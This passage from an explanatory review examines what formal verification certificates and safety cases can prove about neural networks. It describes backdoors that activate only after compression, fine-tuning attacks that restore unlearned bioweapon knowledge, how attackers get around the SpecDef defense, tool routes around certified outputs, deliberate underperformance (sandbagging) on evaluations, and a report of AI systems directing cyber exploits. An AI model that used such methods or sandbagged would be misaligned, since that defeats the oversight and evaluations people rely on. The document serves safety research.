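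The proof has to be about the quantized network itself. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) gives an example in which rounding a small network's numbers to six binary places makes it violate a property it had satisfied. Exact verification may also be harder for a quantized network than for an unquantized one. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes NP and is probably larger.

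A certificate that relies on a causal mask or a weight of exactly zero survives rounding, because zero times any finite number is zero on a computer too. Rounding can break a certificate that relies on terms canceling to zero. Suppose a developer edits a head's write matrix $W$ so that $RW = 0$ for some read matrix $R$, then stores $W$ in bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format. Each entry may change by up to 0.4%, so the Frobenius norm of the change is at most 0.4% of that of $W$. If $W$ has 64 equal gains, its Frobenius norm is eight times its operator norm, so the closed connection could reopen with a gain of up to about 3% of $\|R\|\,\|W\|$.

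### Compression can undo a safety measure

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantizing an unlearned model can bring the knowledge back. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that if unlearning moves a weight by less than half the distance between two neighboring permitted values, the old and new weights may round to the same value. With permitted values 0.1 apart, for example, 0.32 and 0.34 both round to 0.3. If this happens to most weights, the quantized model is nearly the same as a quantized copy of the original, so a limit proved for the unlearned model may not hold after quantization.

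An attacker can also plant a backdoor that does nothing until someone compresses the model. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, trained an image classifier with such a backdoor. Reducing the rank of its last weight matrix from 10 to 8 raised the trigger's success rate from 10% (chance level) to 96%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

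### Which updates leave a certificate intact?

Suppose an update changes a matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$. For every input $x$, the length of $(W+\Delta W)x$ is at most the length of $Wx$ plus the length of $\Delta W x$, so

$$\|W+\Delta W\| \le \|W\| + \|\Delta W\|, \qquad \|R(W+\Delta W)\| \le \|RW\| + \|R\|\,\|\Delta W\|.$$

The same reasoning applies to the earlier limit of 1.39 on what a head can write along a direction $u$, which came from $\sqrt d \approx 27.7$ and $\|W_{OV}^{\top}u\| = 0.05$. Suppose the safety requirement is that the head never writes more than 2. After the update, the limit is at most

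$$27.7\,\left(0.05 + \|\Delta W^{\top}u\|\right),$$

which stays below 2 for every update with an operator norm of up to 0.022.

Larger updates may be harmless too. LoRA fine-tuning adds a matrix of low rank, and the simplest case is $\Delta W = c\,p\,q^{\top}$, where $p$ and $q$ have length 1 and $c$ is positive. This update makes the head write along $p$ in response to inputs along $q$. The length of $\Delta W^{\top}u$ is then $c\,|p\cdot u|$:

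| Size of update, $c$ | Alignment, $\lvert p\cdot u\rvert$ | New limit on the write | Still below 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.66 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 29.1 | No |

All four updates have rank one, so low rank alone doesn't keep the certificate valid. Someone who has the updated weights can recompute the limit in almost no time. Changes to other heads and layers don't affect this limit, because it covers every normalized input the head could receive.

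A certificate for a whole model is more sensitive because the layers' gains multiply. In the earlier twelve-layer example, if fine-tuning raises each layer's gain from 0.5 to 0.55, the bound on how much a change can grow rises from 130 to 192.

### Could a certificate cover every small update?

A proved limit could in principle survive fine-tuning. In the earlier toy network, $v$ is never above 1, and the forbidden token has the highest logit only if that logit, $10\max(0, v-1)$, exceeds 5. The 1 in this formula is the neuron's threshold. If fine-tuning changes only the threshold, the logit can exceed 5 only if the threshold falls below 0.5. A certificate could therefore cover every change to the threshold smaller than 0.5.

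*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case bounds for weight changes in one layer, several layers or all of them. Evans and Tanner use a radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,L_\theta)$, the same form as the earlier radius for changes to the input. Here $m$ is again the top logit's lead on a given input, but $L_\theta$ measures how fast the logits change when the weights change. If the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is less than this radius, the update cannot alter the network's choice on that input.

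For one image and ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, the measured $m$ was 2.55 and the estimated $L_\theta$ was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. Setting 10% of the weights to zero changed the weights by 0.0020, which is within that radius, so the label should not have changed, and it didn't. The label changed only when 17% of the weights were set to zero. This isn't strictly a proof, because $L_\theta$ is an estimate at the original weights, and it covers only one image.

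The radius is also small compared with the changes made by ordinary training. At a low learning rate of 0.00001, the first step of Adam, a standard training algorithm, moves each weight by about that amount. Across ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights, this gives a step of length 0.033, ten times the radius.

More fundamentally, an attacker who has the weights isn't limited to small changes and can turn the model into any other model with the same architecture. Only limits that follow from size, depth and wiring survive every update, and an attacker can get around these by adding layers.

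### Unlearning undone in 16 steps

A little training can greatly change what a model is able to do. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn biology that could help someone build a weapon. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%.

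| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted nearly all the attacks but left the model barely able to write fluently. The TAR model scored 0.12 on a test of longer answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

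After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack scored barely above chance, but tampering recovered almost all of the knowledge. So even a valid proof that no prompt could bring out the knowledge would not have shown that it was gone.

These experiments used only one base model, but newer work has found similar results. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tested ten earlier defenses at several learning rates. At the highest rate, the attacks raised accuracy on the same kind of test above 60% in about 20 to 126 steps. The model that resisted longest came from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered the training data instead of removing knowledge afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and found that current defenses mostly failed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk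 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so defenses can only make this harder.

One defense, SpecDef from *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, does come with a proof, but the proof only holds against people who aren't trying to defeat the defense. SpecDef multiplies the largest gains of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same but training becomes unstable. With a factor of 10,000 in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to relearn the biology ruined the model at every learning rate tested.

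An attacker who spots the extra layers can multiply them back into their neighbors. The paper also proves that an attacker can split each layer into $k$ layers, which reduces a largest gain of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $k = 4$, a gain of 10,000 becomes 10, and the computation required grows only linearly with the size of the model. The length of an update is also a poor measure of its effect. In SpecDef, the original and protected models compute the same function, but the same small training step can improve one and severely degrade the other.

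A company that keeps its weights private can check the model again after every customer's fine-tuning, and may also be able to repeat the unlearning. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) doesn't resist full fine-tuning, but in experiments, adding the same weight change again afterwards preserved the unlearning's effect.

### The model obeys, but the door opens

A certificate can hold in every forward pass while the whole system still does what the certificate was meant to prevent. Suppose a company connects a language model to an electronic lock whose code is 7294. The model's vocabulary contains "7294" as a single token, and someone proves that no prompt makes the model pick that token. The code also wasn't in the training data.

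Now an email arrives that says the code is one more than 7293, and the company's software adds it to the model's prompt. The model sends "7293 + 1" to a calculator, which returns 7294. The software sends the result to the lock, and the door opens. The certificate is still true because the model never picked the forbidden token. The email supplied the missing knowledge, and the calculator computed the code.

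Even without the calculator, the model could output "72" and then "94", two permitted tokens that the software would join into "7294". It could also call another model that the certificate doesn't cover.

Tools can get around capacity limits in the same way. A model too small to hold three gigabytes of random data can still reproduce them if it can run commands on a computer that has them, because it only has to write a one-line copy command.

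The simplest solution for the lock is to make it ignore all codes that come from the model. A short program can enforce this, and proving that program correct is far easier than proving anything about the model. But this only stops the model from sending the code to the lock directly. The model could still tell the code to a visitor, who could type it in.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for combining controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each fails in different ways. One open problem it lists is a model's ability to combine permitted pieces of knowledge into something forbidden. Controls on the surrounding system also depend on who runs it because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its external filters.

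## How far could these certificates support a safety case?

The certificate for the electronic lock was correct, but the door still opened because the software around the model allowed other ways to open it. To show that the door stays shut, a company would need claims about the model, the software, the lock and the people who use it. A safety case sets out such claims and uses them to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that nuclear power, aviation and several other industries already rely on safety cases. The developer has to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

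### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. Claims can be broad, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", or narrow, such as "the model solved fewer than 10 of these 50 puzzles". Arguments connect broad claims to narrower ones, either by splitting a claim into parts or by replacing it with one that is easier to check. Evidence directly supports the narrowest claims and can be a test result, an expert's opinion or a mathematical proof.

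A defeater is a reason the evidence might not support the claim. Suppose a developer argues that a model is bad at finding security holes because it fails a set of puzzles. This argument holds only if the puzzles resemble real software. One defeater is that the evaluators, under pressure to release the model, may have chosen puzzles that it happens to fail.

An inability argument is an argument that a system cannot do something harmful even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for one about cyberattacks. The template lists combinations of attacker, method and target, starting with the easiest, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then test the model on puzzles where it must find a hidden string in a computer system. The claim holds if the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity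 apprentice".

The template's evidence therefore comes from running the model, so it could miss a capability if the evaluators didn't find the best prompts and tools, or if the model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list four assumptions behind any inability argument. The developer must have thought of every relevant capability, tested each one, made the tests realistic, and got close to the model's best performance. They say that many of the assumptions their arguments need have not yet been confidently satisfied.

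In a footnote to the same paper, Balesni and colleagues say that an argument for inability could instead rest on an understanding of the system. For example, GPT-2's architecture and training data show that it cannot process audio. A certificate from the weights would be evidence of this kind. But they add that such arguments get harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a system may acquire abilities it lacks. A model that cannot process audio might install a speech recognition program.

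*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes formal methods and evidence about a model's mechanisms among its seven families of evidence. Buhl and colleagues also mention formal verification but describe the field as nascent.

Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to matter less over time, because models will eventually become capable of causing serious harm. Developers will then have to argue that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model reliably chooses not to cause it. Some models already seem able to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Nobody can prove such models incapable of cyberattacks, but proofs could still support arguments about safeguards,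 for instance by showing that a filter program works as intended.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction $p$ of all prompts. If someone draws $n$ prompts independently at random, the probability of seeing no harmful answer is $(1-p)^n$. A 95% confidence bound rules out every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining $p$ satisfies

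$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

About 300 clean trials therefore show that the rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299 and credits the general bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A million trials without a harmful answer lower the bound to three in a million. If users send a billion prompts a day, that still allows 3,000 harmful answers a day. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety requirement that keeps the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. Showing this from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. The bound also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which is false if an attacker chooses them.

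Kaur also calculates how much a clean test, one with no harmful answers, should change someone's mind. The calculation compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is $p$ with the hypothesis that it is half that. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If $p$ is 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for that rate. If $p$ is 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. When $p$ is below about 1 in 750, exactly one harmful answer among the 520 is more informative than a clean result. Even 100,000 clean prompts favor the lower rate by less than a factor of two if $p$ is below 1.4 in 100,000.

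Skilled attacks can provide more evidence per attempt. If a team of testers could break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt would be nine times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the team could break 90% of both, a failed attempt would not be evidence either way, despite the team's high success rate.

The same calculation works for certificates. Suppose a verifier certifies 60% of the models that have some property and, because of bugs, one in 100,000 of those that lack it. A certificate is then 60,000 times as likely for a model that has the property as for one that lacks it. This factor applies even if the models that lack the property fail on only a single input, which random tests would almost never find. Showing that the verifier's error rate is that low is the hard part, and a verified proof checker would help.

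### Secrets that random checks miss

Feng and Stiller measured what limited testing misses by also running every prompt in a fixed set. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorize invented 16-character access codes, then to refuse to reveal the codes. Two models, three levels of refusal training and eight codes each made 48 cases. For each case, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure. The models always picked the most likely token, and a program checked each answer for the code.

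In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt revealed the code. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41% of these cases. Most of these misses would come from 13 cases with seven or fewer leaking prompts. If only one prompt leaks, a sample that size misses it 94% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires testing 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts.

The statistical bound is correct but doesn't rule out these leaks. If 256 random prompts are all clean, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 leak, which still allows for one leaking prompt or seven.

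Choosing prompts more cleverly found more leaks but still missed most of them. Feng and Stiller tried a method that favors prompts similar to those that have already leaked. After 256 prompts, it had typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. But it found no leaks in about 43% of the leaking cases, because it had no leaks to compare prompts with until it found the first one.

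Even when all 4,096 prompts are tested, the result can depend on how the computer runs them. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches of eight instead of singly, 31 of the 48 cases leaked instead of 30. In the extra case, one prompt leaked in a batch but not alone. Across all 48 cases, 2,658 prompts leaked under at least one condition, and 342 of those leaked under only one. Repeating the single runs in the same order reproduced every answer exactly.

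The case that changed also shows why the domain matters. The model did not reveal the code on any of that case's 4,096 prompts when each was run individually, so it passed a complete check. But a separate automated search, which wrote its own prompts, got the model to reveal the code.

### When no feasible test is enough

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning examine what tests can prove about the absence of a behavior. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that random samples are enough to estimate any model's average performance, but that proving a model never fails is much harder. The proof compares a program that never fails with one that fails only on a single block of consecutive inputs, whose position the tester doesn't know.

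If the inputs are strings of $n$ bits and the block contains $W$ of them, the probability that any of $T$ tests hits the block is at most $TW/2^n$. For 64-bit inputs and a block of two million inputs, a trillion tests would all miss it at least 89% of the time. The failing program can be short because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, so limiting the program's size doesn't help the tester.

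As with Agarwal's one-weight example, this limit applies only to testers who cannot look inside the program, because anyone who reads it can see the two numbers immediately.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a statistical test against a threshold $p$ chosen in advance. They find that several widely cited evaluations used too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims imply. Checking results as they come in can reduce the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent. Claims about several capabilities need more trials for each one, about $5.3/p$ clean trials instead of $3/p$ with a standard correction for ten capabilities.

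These results fit the assessment in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A certificate could rule out such a capability if someone can define it precisely enough and prove that the network lacks it.

### A narrow claim: the classifier never approves an input in D

Suppose a hospital drug pump uses a small neural network to approve or refuse each request to change the dose. The network's five inputs include the patient's weight and the requested rate. Region $D$ contains all requests for more than 10 milligrams an hour for a patient under 40 kilograms. The network approves a request when its output $f$ is positive.

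A complete verifier proves that $f$ is at most −0.3 everywhere in $D$. A separate proof shows that rounding changes $f$ by at most 0.001. The safety case needs four claims:

1. The pump changes the dose only if the network approves.
2. Every dangerous request reaches the network as an input in $D$.
3. The network never approves an input in $D$.
4. The pump runs exactly the network that the certificate describes.

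If all four are true, the pump never carries out a dangerous request. The certificate proves only the third, but it proves it completely. The table lists the main defeaters of the whole argument:

| Defeater | Does the certificate close it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The network approves an untested input in $D$ | Yes | – |
| Someone searches for an input in $D$ that gets approval | Yes | – |
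| A hidden trigger makes the network approve an input in $D$ | Yes | – |
| Rounding turns a refusal into an approval | Yes, with the rounding proof | – |
| The verifier has a bug | Only if a trusted checker confirms the proof | A verified checker |
| Someone updates or replaces the network | No | Comparing digital fingerprints, then certifying again |
| Some dangerous requests lie outside $D$ | No | Medical review of $D$ |
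| A nurse enters the wrong weight | No | Scales connected to the pump |
| A manual override bypasses the network | No | Design of the pump |

Suppose that, in every million dangerous requests, the network would wrongly approve 100, and wrong weights would lead to another 50 approvals. The certificate eliminates only the first 100, which cuts the overall risk by two-thirds. Further work on the network wouldn't reduce the remaining risk.

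The certificate is much stronger than a test because it covers every input in $D$. A tester would need three million trials without an approval to show with 95% confidence that the network approves fewer than one in a million of those inputs, and the network might still approve some. Verifiers already handle networks of this size.

As with the lock, however, it would be simpler to use a few lines of ordinary code to refuse every request in $D$ before it reaches the network. A definition of $D$ that is precise enough for a verifier is usually precise enough for a filter too. Certificates are more useful for properties that a filter cannot easily enforce, such as "raising the requested rate never turns a refusal into an approval". This property compares two requests, so a filter can't enforce it by looking at one request alone. A verifier could check it by treating two copies of the pump's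 network as one larger network.

### A broad claim: the model cannot help build a weapon

The same approach for a language model would start from a claim like "nobody can use this model to build a weapon that they couldn't build without it". One could try to support it with three claims:

1. Any answer that helps someone build a weapon belongs to a defined set $F$.
2. The model never gives an answer in $F$, whatever the prompt.
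3. Nobody changes the model or connects it to anything that supplies what it lacks.

The argument fails at its first claim because whether an answer helps depends on the reader as well as the text, and no set of texts captures that dependence exactly. An expert may learn nothing from a page that saves a beginner months of work, and a brief hint might be useful only to the expert. This is why Goemans and colleagues discuss experiments that measure how much people improve when they use a model.

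If $F$ is a list of particular instructions, it doesn't include paraphrases of them. If $F$ includes all the chemistry or engineering that might be relevant, the second claim is false for any useful model, so no sound method could prove it. A developer could instead define $F$ as whatever a judge program flags, but a proof would then not cover anything the judge cannot recognize. A user could also spread a project over fifty harmless-looking questions, so that no single answer is in $F$.

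If a developer did have a perfect judge, they could put it behind the model and replace every flagged answer with a refusal. Feng and Stiller point out that a trusted filter of this kind gives a guarantee without any analysis of the model. A certificate would add little as long as the developer kept the weights private and the filter in place. If the developer published the weights, users could remove the filter, but they could also fine-tune the model, and the certificate would not cover the fine-tuned model. Cases in between, such as a customer who runs a sealed copy without a filter, are probably uncommon.

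Even with a good definition of $F$, nobody could currently prove the second claim, because existing proofs about a model's outputs on every input are limited to very small models.

The third claim depends on things outside the model. Fine-tuning can restore knowledge, and a search engine can supply it. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build on a model that its owner may update without notice. After an update, a company might be relying on a certificate for weights no longer in use.

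Certificates could still support smaller parts of a safety case. A developer might prove that a customer's adapter is too small to contain a particular random encryption key file, or that a filter program blocks every string on a list. Such proofs are useful, but most of the argument about weapons would rest on evaluations, expert judgment and access controls.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious program for using proofs in AI safety is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2024. Goemans and colleagues say it aims to produce AI systems with highly reliable quantitative safety guarantees. These approaches combine a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, with a specification of which effects are unacceptable. A verifier then has to prove that, according to the world model,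 the system meets the specification.

Advocates can argue that if a failure is both rare and catastrophic, no feasible number of clean trials gives enough assurance, and waiting for the first failure is unacceptable. Engineers in other fields already use mathematical models to predict how a design will behave under conditions they cannot test.

The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand or certify a large network. An untrusted AI system could design a controller for the pump and write a proof that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and people would install only the controller. The AI system's workings and goals wouldn't matter, provided that the specification is right and the system has no other way to influence the world. This avoids most of the obstacles to proofs about transformers, because the proof is about the controller,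 which can be small and simple.

Critics answer that the specification and the world model are the bottleneck. A proof about the pump's effect on patients needs a model of how the drug acts in the body. If that model leaves out an interaction with another drug, the pump can still harm a patient even though the proof is valid. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what millions of people will do with its answers. Neither more computing power nor an AI system that writes perfect proofs would solve this.

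The safety case literature partly supports the critics. Goemans and colleagues say that perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI is uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases rely on systems built to a precise specification, but developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it.

The weapon example also supports the critics, since the argument failed before any analysis of the weights, but it doesn't show that the program is hopeless. Advocates could accept that nobody will prove a general chatbot safe and argue that the riskiest tasks should go to narrow systems with checkable outputs. That would work for controllers, circuit designs and much software. However, people would have to give up open-ended use, which companies currently sell, wherever they wanted a guarantee.

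A correct proof can also mislead the people who decide whether to deploy a system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety cases are becoming detached from human understanding, partly because AI can now produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain a safety case's argument, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it. A hospital manager deciding whether to use the pump wouldn't need to follow the verifier's calculations, but would need to know that they don't cover errors in entering the patient's weight.

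### Proofs that depend on understanding the model

Proofs like those by Gross and colleagues need a detailed explanation of how a model works, and fewer researchers at the leading companies are now trying to produce one. In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had for years aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of bad behavior.

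Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs reveals less, and real incidents need investigation now. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Neither change shows that proofs based on mechanisms are impossible, but the tools these teams now favor will mostly produce estimates and warnings. A monitor that usually detects deception can be good evidence in a safety case, but its developers would have to establish its error rate by testing, which has limits for rare events.

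Some researchers, including Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, are more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, finding explanations for large models could become much easier. To turn them into certificates, someone would still have to bound everything each explanation leaves out, on every input in the domain.
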